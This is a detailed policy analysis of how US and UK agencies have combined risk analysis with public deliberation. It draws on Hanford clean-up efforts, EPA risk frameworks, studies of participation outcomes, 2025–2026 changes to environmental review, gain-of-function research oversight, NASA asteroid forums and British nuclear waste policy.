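The National Academies committee accepted that analysts use judgement, since every simplification needs some, but it worried that agencies would substitute the judgements built into a technique for public discussion. Agencies need routine procedures that will survive a challenge in court, so a formula can be very attractive. The committee wrote that if participants cannot see how values affect the results, "the analysis begins to take over the decision". The National Research Council's *Decision Making for the Environment* (2005) repeated the warning about hidden values nine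 years later.

The committee said that participants need to understand a technique's value assumptions, even if they cannot follow all the mathematics. They should be able to question the analysts and have the calculation repeated with different assumptions. In the town's clean-up, for example, they could ask for the results with another cost scale or with fairness as a third criterion. The committee wanted agencies to experiment with these techniques in particular fields and measure whether they improved people's understanding and decision-making. It advised agencies not to make the techniques a routine basis for decisions until there was such evidence.

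## What agencies did with the approach and how well it worked

One of the longest records of public involvement in risk analysis comes from the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State. Hanford covers 560 square miles, and the Columbia River runs through it. According to the Exposure Scenarios Task Force (2002), whose members had many different interests in the site, Hanford made more than two thirds of the country's plutonium. Production left about 54 million gallons of high-level radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks and created more than 1,400 other waste sites.

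The Department of Energy (DOE) runs Hanford and is responsible for cleaning it up. In 1989 it signed the Tri-Party Agreement with its two regulators, the EPA and Washington's Department of Ecology. The agreement set a legally binding schedule and included a plan for involving the public.

### What the land would be for

In 1992, four years before the National Academies committee published its proposal, DOE convened a Future Site Uses Working Group. According to Hanford Challenge's *Inheriting Hanford*, the group had to identify possible uses for the site, choose the clean-up each use would require, and look for shared priorities.

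These tasks belong to problem formulation, but they also affect the risk estimate, because assessors need to know who will be on the land. They describe this in an exposure scenario, a set of conditions under which people or wildlife could come into contact with the waste. Suppose an hour on a contaminated field gives a person one unit of dose. A resident who spends 16 hours a day on the land, 350 days a year, receives 5,600 units a year. A hiker who spends eight hours there on ten days a year receives 80. The resident's dose is 70 times the hiker's, so making the land safe for residents may mean removing far more of the contamination. Toxicologists cannot use their science to determine whether anyone should live at Hanford in a hundred years.

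The 1992 group met for a year. A decade later, according to the Exposure Scenarios Task Force, the three agencies still referred to its report when they made clean-up decisions. The Department of Energy's *Final Hanford Comprehensive Land-Use Plan Environmental Impact Statement* (1999) presented several plans for at least the next 50 years. Each plan, except the no-action option, was the one preferred by a tribal, federal, state or local agency. Price, of the state regulator, still included the group in his history of the subject, *Hanford Land Use Exercises* (2023). The group clearly influenced how the agencies thought about the problem, but this does not show whether it improved the clean-up.

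### The Columbia River assessment

The Columbia River Comprehensive Impact Assessment was much closer to what the 1996 committee had in mind. It was meant to find out how Hanford's waste affected the river and the people and wildlife that depend on it. The three agencies began negotiating over the study in 1993, because DOE's previous work on the river had not satisfied its regulators, the tribes or most of the public interest groups.

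The fullest favourable account is Holland's *The Challenge of Building Technical and Stakeholder Credibility* (1999). Holland worked for the Department of Ecology and represented it on the project. He wrote that for the first two years DOE mostly made decisions, announced them and then defended them. DOE held workshops and consulted the tribes, but many people still distrusted it. It also listed more than 4,500 relevant documents and released the classified ones, which eased the suspicion that it was withholding data.

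Two later changes made more difference. DOE, which had at first refused independent technical review, let a neutral party choose six reviewers and let three tribes choose one more each. Then, in August 1995, DOE gave outsiders seats on the team that managed the study. The team had one representative each from DOE, the EPA, the Department of Ecology, the Yakama, Umatilla and Nez Perce tribes, the state of Oregon and the Hanford Advisory Board, which DOE had chartered in 1994 to bring together local and regional interests.

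The team met every week for two years. The members soon agreed that the work DOE had planned would not address their concerns, and divided the project into two parts. The first was a screening assessment that would use data from 1990 to 1994 to identify where existing contamination was most likely to do harm. The second was a document that would list the requirements for a comprehensive assessment.

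The team influenced many details of the screening assessment. The team and the contractor, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reduced a list of 326 candidate substances to 12 radioactive substances and 16 other chemicals. The contractor had cut a list of 368 local species to 93. The team added 88 more for consideration, and together they chose 43 to study. The team also asked the contractor to calculate every human health risk twice, once with a single value for each input and once with a range of values.

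The contractor developed seven scenarios for human exposure, including industrial work, recreation and living beside the river. The tribal representatives wrote five more, based on Native American ways of life. The tribal scenarios are the best evidence from this case for the substantive reason for participation. People who fish and gather food along the river may be exposed to contamination in ways that visitors are not, and the tribes knew far more than the contractor about how their members used the river.

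Kinney and Leschine (2002), in *A Procedural Evaluation of an Analytic‐Deliberative Process*, were less impressed. They judged the project by a model from Thomas Webler, who held that public participation should be fair and competent. Roughly, this means people should have an equal chance to speak and to challenge others, and the group should have the knowledge and procedures it needs to reach sound conclusions. Kinney and Leschine found many failures that affected both. Representatives of the tribes and other interest groups lacked the technical resources to make factual claims or challenge DOE's. DOE and its contractors did not challenge the tribal representatives' claims about how things ought to be.

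This resembles the way the decision analysts divide work between experts and the public. At Hanford it meant neither side had to defend its position properly. The tribes could not fully test the models, and DOE did not say which of the tribes' demands it would refuse.

The members never agreed on what "comprehensive" meant. In Holland's account, the team wanted to know the combined effect of all Hanford's waste for as long as any of it remained hazardous, possibly thousands of years. It also wanted to include effects on culture and the local economy. Kinney and Leschine added that the members disagreed about how much the clean-up would reduce the risks, and that it became less and less clear how the study would influence DOE's decisions.

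The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because they concern different stages of the work. Holland wrote that controversy ended once the team had understood and resolved a technical issue, but his examples come from the screening assessment, where the choices were fairly specific. The dispute over "comprehensive" was about the much larger study that would follow, and how much DOE would have to do. Holland also argued that the outsiders had improved the project's scientific credibility, but he had helped run the process, so his opinion is weaker evidence than an independent review of the results would be.

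In *Characterizing Risks*, Stuart Harris and Barbara Harper show that tribal staff could challenge DOE's science. Harris represented the Umatilla tribes on the river team, and Harper worked for the Yakama Nation. They criticised a separate DOE study of nuclear waste disposal for assuming that nobody would return to Hanford for thousands of years, and so estimating doses only for people outside the site. They objected that the tribes had kept the right to hunt, fish and gather plants on the land under treaties signed in 1855. They also said that DOE was wrong to describe a tribal exposure scenario as not fully reviewed by scientists, since it had appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. Tribal staff may still have lacked the money and time to check DOE's models throughout a two-year project.

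In April 1997 the river team issued a draft report. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Screening assessment and requirements for a comprehensive assessment* (1997) describes the second part as defining a new way for affected people to participate before decisions are made. In July, DOE declined to continue the project in the way the team had recommended. It agreed that someone should assess the cumulative effects on the river, but it gave the work to its own groundwater project and refused to add it to the binding clean-up schedule. Holland wrote that the trust the team had built over two years "was shattered within two months".

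By November, DOE was planning a new group to discuss the river and groundwater. Under the plan in *Statement of Work for Facil Services, CRCIA, Vadose, etc* (Stewart, 1997), this group would "provide input to DOE". Those who joined the first discussions were not certain of a place in it. The river team had been unusual because outsiders helped make decisions about the study, whereas DOE was now offering them a chance to comment.

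Some of the same disagreements came up again in 2002, when the agencies needed exposure scenarios for the most contaminated part of the site. More than 100 people attended the Exposure Scenarios Task Force's first two-day meeting. Members again wanted assessors to calculate risks for as long as the waste remained hazardous. Some objected to DOE's proposal to restrict groundwater use for at least 150 years. The task force could report its members' values, but the agencies would write the scenarios.

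### The Hanford Risk Review Project

In January 2014 DOE asked the Consortium for Risk Evaluation with Stakeholder Participation (CRESP), a group of universities that it funds, to rate the risks still to be dealt with at Hanford. CRESP divided the remaining work into 64 units, such as a burial ground or a set of tanks. For each unit it considered how likely a fire, earthquake or other event was to release contamination, and what the release could do to people, groundwater, the river and wildlife. It did this for the present, the clean-up period and two periods afterwards.

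Outsiders could comment on the draft method in September 2014, before CRESP had rated most of the site. CRESP's *Project Description* reports that CRESP received more than 300 comments and revised the method in response to them and to some trial cases. Asking this early was sensible, because people had less opportunity to judge the method by whether they liked its results. But CRESP had already planned the project with a core team of senior officials from DOE, the EPA and the state. The tribes and the Hanford Advisory Board were not on that team, and CRESP left all decisions about managing the risks to DOE and its regulators.

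CRESP's *Hanford Risk Review Project* presents the final results, published in August 2018, which showed that the current risk to the public was low and that workers on the site faced the highest risks. The public risk was low partly because DOE kept almost everyone out and nobody drank the contaminated groundwater. This is a fair description of present exposure, but being kept out is itself a loss for a tribe with a treaty right to use the land. CRESP partly allowed for this kind of objection by rating damage to groundwater separately, whether or not anyone drank the water. It described cultural resources but gave them no overall rating.

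The Hanford Advisory Board asked DOE to stop the risk study after the first results came out in 2015. According to Exchange Monitor's *Hanford Advisory Board Calls for Cutting Off Risk Study Funding*, the board wanted DOE to spend the money on cleaning up the site and feared that officials would use the results to justify doing less. In one of its earliest pieces of advice, the board had told DOE that the tribes and the public must take part in risk assessment itself, and had warned against using comparisons between weapons sites to justify budget cuts.

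The cost was a weak objection, because the announced $4 million was about 0.16 per cent of the roughly $2.5 billion that DOE was spending at Hanford each year. The fear about how DOE would use the results was more reasonable. The Environmental Management Advisory Board's *Review of Risk Informing Environmental Cleanup Priorities for Hanford* (2018) recommended that DOE use the ratings as a major tool for setting priorities. It also recommended that, if the ratings conflicted with existing clean-up agreements, DOE and its regulators consider whether to renegotiate them. New agreements could put the most urgent work first without reducing the total, and the board wanted DOE to discuss the options with local people and the tribes. Still, the assessment could help to reopen commitments that the public had already debated, even though CRESP had carefully separated it from any decision.

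### The EPA keeps the four steps

The 1996 committee took its main example of a failed summary from the EPA, but the agency continued to use the Red Book's four steps. In January 2007 another National Research Council committee asked EPA offices how they assessed risks. The National Academies' *Environmental Protection Agency Program and Region Responses to Questions from the Committee* reprints their answers. The air office wrote that it followed the Red Book's 1983 model and believed the model "remains sound". It also asked the committee to remember that the office worked to legal deadlines with increasingly tight resources. The office for pesticides and toxic substances also relied on the four steps.

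The EPA had nevertheless broadened some of its questions. The pesticide office had to add up a person's exposure to a pesticide from food, water and home use, and to consider other pesticides that harm the body in the same way. It also had to consider whether children were more vulnerable. The air office often estimated the combined risk from all the pollutants that a type of industry emitted, both for the most exposed person and for the wider population. People had raised concerns like these about Alar and the East Liverpool incinerator. However, much of the change came from legislation. Congress had imposed the pesticide requirements in 1996, so the EPA could meet them without asking the public to help frame each assessment.

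*Science and Decisions*, the committee's 2009 report, kept the four steps but put them in the middle of a longer process. Officials, assessors and interested parties would first discuss the problem and the available options, so that the assessment could compare those options. Managers would then use the results to choose among them. The committee wanted outsiders to take part in every phase, with time limits so that they could not delay the decision indefinitely.

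The EPA adopted much of this in its 2014 *Framework for Human Health Risk Assessment to Inform Decision Making*. The framework tells assessors to plan the scope and formulate the problem before they begin, to involve the public and affected communities, and to suit the assessment to the decision it will inform. This is a significant change from the agency's 1995 policy, in which characterization was a closing summary. But the framework is guidance, and managers can decide how much participation each case needs. Residents who want the EPA to study a different question can cite the framework, but it does not give them a right to an answer.

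### Deliberation among experts and managers

Two other agencies used the word "deliberation" more prominently than the EPA did, but mainly for discussions among their own staff and other specialists. NASA's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Handbook* (2010) describes how to choose between designs for a mission or a system. Analysts estimate how each option would perform on safety, cost, schedule and technical goals, and how uncertain each estimate is. Decision makers then deliberate with the analysts, technical experts and organisations with a stake in the mission. The decision makers may reject some options or ask for more analysis before they choose.

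The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a similar proposal in 2012 as NUREG-2150, *A Proposed Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. George Apostolakis, who had designed the landfill study with Susan Pickett, was by then a commissioner and led the task force that wrote it. It proposed that the agency identify a problem and its options, analyse them, deliberate, carry out the decision and monitor the results. The deliberation is chiefly for staff and managers to weigh the analysis together with matters it leaves out, though the public can still comment through the Commission's usual procedures.

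Deliberation among NASA managers fits the 1996 committee's broad definition of the term. It is also useful, because managers who have to discuss a model's weaknesses are less likely to treat its result as the decision. When NASA chooses between two valves, the people with relevant knowledge may all work for the agency or its contractors. The case for wider participation is stronger when outsiders bear part of the risk, as they do when NASA launches radioactive material. For those decisions, deliberation among managers only partly meets the substantive reason for participation and does very little to meet the normative one.

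### What the comparative studies found

Single cases such as the Columbia River assessment cannot show whether participation generally improves decisions. A 2008 National Research Council review, edited by Thomas Dietz and Paul Stern, examined the wider evidence. It judged processes by the quality of the decision, how legitimate the parties considered it, and how much the process improved people's ability to take part in future. It concluded that, on average, more participatory processes did better on all three. Stern had also co-edited the 1996 report, so he was reviewing evidence about a proposal he had helped to write. *The Effects of Public Participation*, a chapter of the review, acknowledges that researchers who favour participation may be more likely to study it.

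The largest study it used was by Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford, who collected 239 published or reported cases of public participation in environmental decisions. They rated how well each case met five goals: improving the quality of the decision, including public values, resolving conflict, building trust and informing the public. They then sorted the cases by how intensively people participated. Fewer than a quarter of the processes built around public meetings and hearings were highly successful, compared with more than 90 per cent of negotiations and mediations.

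Beierle and Cayford warned that intensive processes sometimes reached agreement by leaving people out or ignoring difficult issues. The drinking-water negotiation had this problem when the representative of small suppliers withdrew. Beierle and Cayford also found that other features of a process influenced its success more than whether it was, for example, a hearing or a mediation.

In their results, cases that did well on one goal also tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.57 and a median of 0.46. A correlation of 1 means that two ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. The National Academies concluded with high confidence that agencies do not inevitably have to give up quality to gain legitimacy with the public. That conclusion is reasonable, but many individual decisions could still be both popular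 and bad.

The selection of cases is a serious difficulty for any study of this kind. Officials decide which disputes to send to a mediator, and they may choose those that people are already willing to settle. Suppose there are 100 disputes, of which 40 are easy and 60 are hard. Whatever method officials use, 90 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones end in success. Officials send most of the easy disputes to mediation and most of the hard ones to hearings:

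| Method | Easy disputes | Hard disputes | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 27 of 30 succeed | 1 of 5 succeeds | 28 of 35, or 80 per cent |
| Hearing | 9 of 10 succeed | 11 of 55 succeed | 20 of 65, or 31 per cent |

Mediation appears far better, even though we assumed it makes no difference. Selection can also make participation look worse than it is, if agencies reserve intensive participation for their worst problems. One group of studies covered 20 estuaries in a federal programme that supported participatory planning and 10 outside it. People in the programme rated their policies as more effective and the process as fairer than people outside it did, but they scored lower on a measure of actual cooperation. The National Academies review suggested that the programme's estuaries might have had harder problems to begin with. It also raised the possibility that the programme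 had changed attitudes more than behaviour, or had produced only symbolic progress.

Judith Bradbury's review of eight of DOE's own clean-up sites with public advisory boards found a clearer pattern. The two boards that met for two days every other month, with committees to prepare the work, were rated high on every measure. Four boards had similar committees but met for only three or four hours a month, and were rated slightly above medium. Two with neither arrangement were rated at or near the bottom. The ratings came from participants and observers, and eight sites are too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause. But the pattern fits the Columbia River case, where occasional workshops achieved much less than weekly meetings.

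The review also included studies of large scientific assessments of problems such as climate change and ozone depletion. Ronald Mitchell and his colleagues studied why some of these assessments influenced policy and others did not. They found that assessments had more influence when their users took part in producing them, partly because the results then addressed the users' questions. Their agreement with the literature on public participation is more impressive because they came from a different field and had rarely drawn on it. But an assessment's influence on policy is a poor test of its accuracy.

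*Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*, a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the review's finding that participation has sometimes "done more harm than good". Some agencies had used it to divert people from open opposition into activities that officials found safer. The review recommended that agencies commit to using the results before inviting anyone to take part. The Columbia River case shows why that commitment matters. After two years of good meetings, DOE rejected the team's proposal, and some participants ended up trusting DOE less.

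### Did negotiation keep rules out of court?

Regulatory negotiation offers a better comparison than most, because the EPA makes some rules by negotiation and others in the usual way. In 1997 the legal scholar Cary Coglianese tested supporters' predictions that negotiated rules would take less time and lead to fewer lawsuits. He found that the EPA's negotiated rules had taken about 2.8 years on average, compared with about 3 years for its other rules. Opponents had challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules in court, compared with about 26 per cent of the agency's significant rules as a whole.

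Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each had a 26 per cent chance of a challenge, independently of the others, six or more challenges would still occur about 6 per cent of the time. The figures are stronger evidence against the original promise that negotiation would reduce lawsuits. If it had cut the chance of a challenge in half, to 13 per cent, six or more would occur only about 0.2 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the negotiated rules were no more controversial than the rest, but they may well have been more controversial.

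Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped to develop regulatory negotiation, replied in 2000 that Coglianese had misjudged it. Harter measured how long the rules took to make in a different way and concluded that negotiation had cut the time by roughly a third. He also objected to counting every lawsuit equally, since one may challenge the whole basis of a rule while another concerns a detail that the negotiators never discussed. This criticism is fair, and it suggests that negotiation may have narrowed disputes, although supporters had originally promised that it would prevent them.

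Laura Langbein compared eight negotiated rules with six ordinary ones, using interviews and surveys of 152 participants. They rated the negotiated rules more highly on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the scientific analysis. They rated the two kinds equally on whether the EPA could carry them out, and thought that negotiated rules cost their own organisations more. The National Academies review reported that the negotiated rules led to lawsuits about as often as the others did.

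Langbein's results suggest that people liked the negotiated rules for more than selfish reasons, since they gave them higher marks despite thinking they would cost more. Her sample was smaller than it looks, however, because people who worked on the same rule may share an opinion of it. Statisticians can estimate how much independent information such a sample contains with the formula

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

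where n is the number of people, m is the average number for each rule and ρ measures how similar their answers are. Here n is 152 and m is about 11. If ρ were 0.3, the sample would contain about as much information as 38 independent people. Langbein adjusted her statistics for this problem, but no adjustment can turn 14 rules into a large sample of rules.

### Why satisfaction is a poor measure of quality

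Participants may also rate the science highly because they liked the meetings. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and Coglianese raised it as a general problem with surveys of participants. A member of a friendly, well-run group may rate its fairness, cost-effectiveness and toxicology highly, even if she cannot judge the toxicology. The halo effect could therefore explain some of the correlation between quality and legitimacy in studies that ask participants to rate both.

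An experiment by Joseph Arvai shows that people's approval of a decision can easily change while the decision stays the same. He gave 378 people the same information about the risks and benefits of a NASA plan to use a nuclear generator in space. He told some that the decision rested on expert knowledge, and others that it rested equally on expert knowledge and public participation. The second group supported the decision more, although the two groups ranked the generator's risks similarly.

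Arvai's result supports the instrumental reason for participation. People in the second group who knew little about nuclear generators could sensibly trust a decision more if a wider range of people had examined it. But the experiment also shows that an agency could gain support by announcing that the public had been involved, even if nobody had improved the plan, so public approval doesn't show whether participation made the plan better.

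Dietz, Stern and a colleague randomly assigned people to answer a survey either alone or after talking in small groups. The survey asked how much they would pay to plant trees that would absorb carbon dioxide. Those who had talked considered more issues, and their existing attitudes had less influence on their answers. Discussion did not change the average amount people would pay or make group members' answers more alike. These results count against the idea that discussion always makes people conform, which was one of Sunstein's concerns. Considering more issues is usually a good sign, but it doesn't prove that the answers were better.

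Risk estimates are harder to check, and researchers can seldom test estimates of rare harm against what later happens. If two groups assess the same hazard, researchers can ask specialists to judge the analyses without knowing which group produced them. Researchers can also count the errors each group finds, or compare predicted exposures with later measurements. The evidence in the 2008 review, however, consists largely of ratings by participants and researchers. This evidence gives good reason to think that well-run participation helps people understand a problem and accept a decision, and that it need not damage the science. Researchers have done little to test whether participation makes the estimated probabilities more accurate.

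### Federal practice in 2025 and 2026

Environmental review is the main legal route for Americans to comment on many federal projects before an agency decides. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the effects of major actions and to prepare an environmental impact statement for projects with significant effects. From 1978 the White House Council on Environmental Quality set common rules for these reviews. It published a repeal of those rules in February 2025, effective that April, and made the repeal final in January 2026.

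On 30 June 2025 several departments, including Energy and the Interior, issued their own new procedures for carrying out the National Environmental Policy Act. They moved much of the detail from regulations into guidance, which officials can change more easily. Agencies previously had to publish a draft impact statement and invite comments on it, but under many of the new procedures this is optional. The Act still requires them to ask for comments on alternatives and effects when they announce that they will prepare a statement.

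The public can still comment during problem formulation, which the 1996 committee thought particularly important. But people who cannot see a draft may not discover until the decision is final that the agency has ignored the alternative they suggested or relied on a mistaken assumption about exposure. The committee wanted the findings of an analysis to lead to further discussion, which is no longer required. Agencies can still hold another round of comment if they want one, and shorter reviews will save time and money where nobody has much to add.

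The courts have also given agencies more control over what they study. In May 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that an agency reviewing a proposed railway to carry oil out of a Utah basin did not have to study the effects of separate projects, such as more drilling at one end and more refining at the other. The Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies' choices about the scope and detail of a review. Opponents of a project who think the agency has asked the wrong question now have a weaker case in court.

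President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, issued the same month, affects the assumptions inside risk estimates. It tells agencies to disclose the data, models and uncertainties behind influential scientific work, much as the 1996 committee wanted, and to rely on highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise relevant to the agency's action. An elected president has a good claim to influence how cautious assessments should be, but a general instruction from the White House settles part of the question before the people affected by a particular hazard have discussed it. Assessors must still decide which assumptions are "overly" precautionary, and residents near a waste site may disagree with them.

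## Use on catastrophic risks with little past evidence

At Hanford, assessors could sample the river, and the drinking-water negotiators could ask suppliers to test their water. Such data are unavailable for some hazards because the harm has never happened, or has happened too rarely for past cases to be a good guide. The people at risk may also include everyone alive and many who are not yet born, so no agency could include each of them in the deliberation. Decisions about these hazards fall into the 1996 committee's class of unique decisions with wide impact, for which it advised the most analysis and the broadest participation.

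Governments have tried to combine analysis with deliberation on at least three such hazards: pandemics that start in a laboratory, asteroid impacts, and nuclear waste that stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Nuclear waste is the least catastrophic of them, since a leaking repository would probably harm far fewer people than a pandemic. But it is the only one for which a single recommendation drew on citizens, specialists and a formal model.

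### The review of gain-of-function research

In the dispute over gain-of-function research, the term means experiments that might make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters hope to learn which wild viruses could cause a pandemic, while opponents fear that an altered virus could escape and cause one.

On 17 October 2014 the United States government paused federal funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It also began what it called a deliberative process and gave the lead role to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose members were mostly scientists and physicians. According to NSABB's *Framework for Conducting Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the board had to advise on the design of a study of risks and benefits and then recommend a way to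 evaluate proposed experiments.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's virus research, commissioned the study from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. It also commissioned an ethical analysis. Casagrande (2016), who led the study, described the eight months of work in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. The work had three parts, which covered accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits.

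The board had discussed what the study should cover before the analysts did most of their work, much as the 1996 committee wanted, but most of the people in that discussion were specialists. NSABB's *All Session I Presentations* (2016) lists the questions for the January 2016 meeting where Gryphon presented its results. Discussants, including an NIH virologist and a Stanford microbiologist, had to say which experiments worried them most, whether the assumptions were sound, and whether the study had overstated or understated any risk. These are good questions for experts, but nobody asked a panel of citizens how large a chance of a pandemic they would accept in return for the research.

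The public could watch the board's meetings online and send written comments. The National Academies also held two symposia, which the description of their *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) says were meant to engage "the life sciences community and the broader public". In practice, commenting took a lot of expertise and spare time. Klotz, a scientist at an arms control centre, complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015) that he had less than a month to respond to a thousand pages. He limited himself to the chapter on accidents.

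### How likely is an escape?

Experts had already published wildly different answers. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby started from official records of American high-containment laboratories, which showed four infections among workers in about 2,044 laboratory-years. That is a rate of about 0.2 per cent a year. They put the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic at between 5 and 60 per cent, which gives

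0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012,

or roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory did the work. Allowing for how many people a pandemic might kill, they estimated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who did some of the disputed experiments, replied that the records came from laboratories unlike his own, which took many extra precautions. He calculated that his work would cause a pandemic less than once every 33 billion years. His figure is more than three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate.

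Very little of this gap comes from the small number of recorded infections. Allowing only for chance, four cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5 per cent, a tenfold range. The rest of the gap depends on whether other laboratories' accidents are relevant to Fouchier's laboratory and on how much each precaution reduces the risk. Fouchier was right that a general average may not fit a particular laboratory. But his figure assumes that the precautions work almost perfectly and fail independently, and nobody can check a claim about 33 billion years against experience. Freudenburg's warning about overconfident estimates of rare events applies strongly here. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is correct, the average risk is at least 1 in a million a year.

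The disagreement also determines whether the research is worthwhile. Suppose that an escape would kill 10 million people and that the research would save an average of 100 lives a year. It would save more lives than it cost only if the annual chance of an escape that starts a pandemic were below

100 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1 in 100,000.

The research fails this test on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures and passes easily on Fouchier's. Two people who value lives in the same way would therefore still reach opposite conclusions if they used different figures.

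Gryphon lacked so much basic information about laboratory accidents that it measured risk in relative terms, by comparing altered viruses with natural ones. Suppose an altered virus is five times as likely as the natural one to start a pandemic. The alteration adds 4 in 10,000 to the annual risk if the natural virus's risk is 1 in 10,000, but only 4 in a billion if that risk is 1 in a billion. Officials can use the comparison to help decide which experiments need the closest scrutiny, but not to determine whether the benefits of any experiment outweigh its risks.

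The board used the study mainly for the first purpose. According to NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), the working group revised its draft after the January meeting and the second symposium. The board concluded that only a small subset of the experiments needed additional review before funding, chiefly those likely to produce a virus that was both highly contagious and highly dangerous to humans. It also accepted that some research should not go ahead.

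### What became of the policy

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and gave the extra reviews to a panel inside the health department. This made the review process less open than the process that had produced it. In 2019 the journal *Science* reported that the department had approved two influenza projects without announcing the approvals.

After COVID-19, suspicions about a laboratory origin made the subject far more political. The board recommended changes in 2023, the White House issued a broader policy in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research. That order led to a new policy in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the new policy replaces the earlier rules and could apply to work on any biological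 agent, whereas the 2014 pause covered only three kinds of virus. Borderline proposals need a risk-benefit analysis and approval from an independent review body.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who had long opposed the experiments, welcomed the ban and praised the independent oversight of borderline work. Others thought the wording too vague. In *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, Lipsitch, who had argued for stricter controls, warned that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expected it to discourage infectious disease research in general. According to the article, 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

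Officials can apply a ban without estimating how many people would die, as they can with the rule against any food additive that causes cancer in animals. This helps when the estimates differ by a factor of millions. However, officials still have to judge whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of a forbidden result, and borderline cases require the calculation that Gryphon lacked the data to do.

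### Citizens consider asteroids

In November 2014, a few weeks after the funding pause began, NASA helped to run two one-day forums on its asteroid plans, in Phoenix and Boston. ECAST, a network of universities, science museums and policy groups, organized them. Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, who helped to run the forums, describe them in detail in *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (2015).

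NASA wanted to hear from people who did not already write to it about space, so ECAST gave low priority to applicants who worked in the field or belonged to space advocacy groups. It also favoured people from groups with few applicants, but this only partly corrected the imbalance. People without a high school education made up 14.6 per cent of Arizona's population but 1 per cent of the Phoenix applicants, and they remained scarce among the participants. Tomblin and colleagues warned against treating the results as the opinion of the American public.

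Participants received briefing papers a few days beforehand. On the day, they watched a planetarium show and a short film on each topic, then talked at tables of six to eight with a trained facilitator. They could send technical questions to NASA experts, whose answers appeared on a screen for everyone. ECAST wrote the materials, but NASA managers reviewed the outlines and helped choose the questions. This kept the discussion close to decisions the agency faced, but it also gave the agency considerable influence over what participants learned about the NASA plans they were reviewing.

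In the first session, participants considered how to look for dangerous asteroids. Of 186 people, 88 per cent preferred a telescope in space to more telescopes on the ground or the existing system. In the second, they considered what to do about an asteroid that might hit the Earth, using probabilities supplied by the organizers. In one scenario, an asteroid large enough to devastate the planet had a 10 per cent chance of impact in 20 years. Groups then considered how their answer would change if the chance were 50 per cent or the impact were 50 to 100 years away.

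This was a sensible way to bring numbers into a public discussion, because participants didn't have to estimate the probability and could concentrate on how their choice should depend on it. Many were reluctant to use nuclear explosions unless a very large impact was likely, some would have used them in every scenario, and a few would not have used them even to save the planet. Nuclear explosions were still the most common choice across the ten scenarios, followed closely by hitting the asteroid with a spacecraft. Most people wanted an international group that included NASA to take charge.

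The third session concerned a mission to bring material from an asteroid into orbit around the moon. NASA could capture a whole small asteroid or take a boulder from a larger one. Overall, 76 per cent of participants preferred the boulder, but the figure was 91 per cent in Boston and 62 per cent in Phoenix. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, even allowing for people at the same table influencing one another. If NASA had held only one forum, it would have misjudged the level of agreement among informed citizens.

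The last vote, on Mars, shows how much the reporting of a result can matter:

| Mission | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Send a crew to orbit Mars, with robots on the surface | 48.0% |
| Establish a permanent settlement | 35.2% |
| Land a crew for a short stay | 16.8% |

An official could truthfully report that orbiting Mars was the most popular choice, or that a majority wanted people to land there. The ballot had no question about whether NASA should send anyone to Mars.

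The organizers sent NASA an interim report on the boulder question on 1 December 2014. In March 2015 NASA chose the boulder, emphasizing that this option would test more of the technology needed for later missions, which was also one of the participants' reasons. NASA's engineers could have reached the same decision without the forums, so the agreement is not evidence that the forums changed it. The government cancelled the mission in 2017.

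The effect on planetary defence is also hard to establish. NASA has since approved a space telescope to search for asteroids, but scientists had been proposing one since the 2000s. CSPO, an Arizona State University centre that helped to run the forums, claims some influence on NASA's planetary defence office on its project page, *A Participatory Technology Assessment of NASA's Asteroid Initiative*. Farooque and Kessler wrote in *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* (2023) that the outcome "surprised everyone". Both had worked on the project, Kessler for NASA, so they were well placed to notice any influence but also had reason to look for it.

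### Britain's nuclear waste

British governments had tried for decades to find a permanent way to manage the country's more radioactive waste. Local opposition stopped several plans, and in 1997 the government rejected an underground laboratory at Sellafield. In 2003 it appointed the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) to start again. CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) describes how the committee reached its recommendations through a procedure based partly on Ortwin Renn's work.

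About 5,000 people contributed over four rounds of consultation. Four panels of 12 to 16 citizens met three times and questioned specialists who disagreed with each other. Local and national stakeholders met separately, 568 groups worked through a discussion guide, and 1,305 pupils took part through their schools. The public commented on which options deserved study and which criteria the committee should use to judge them.

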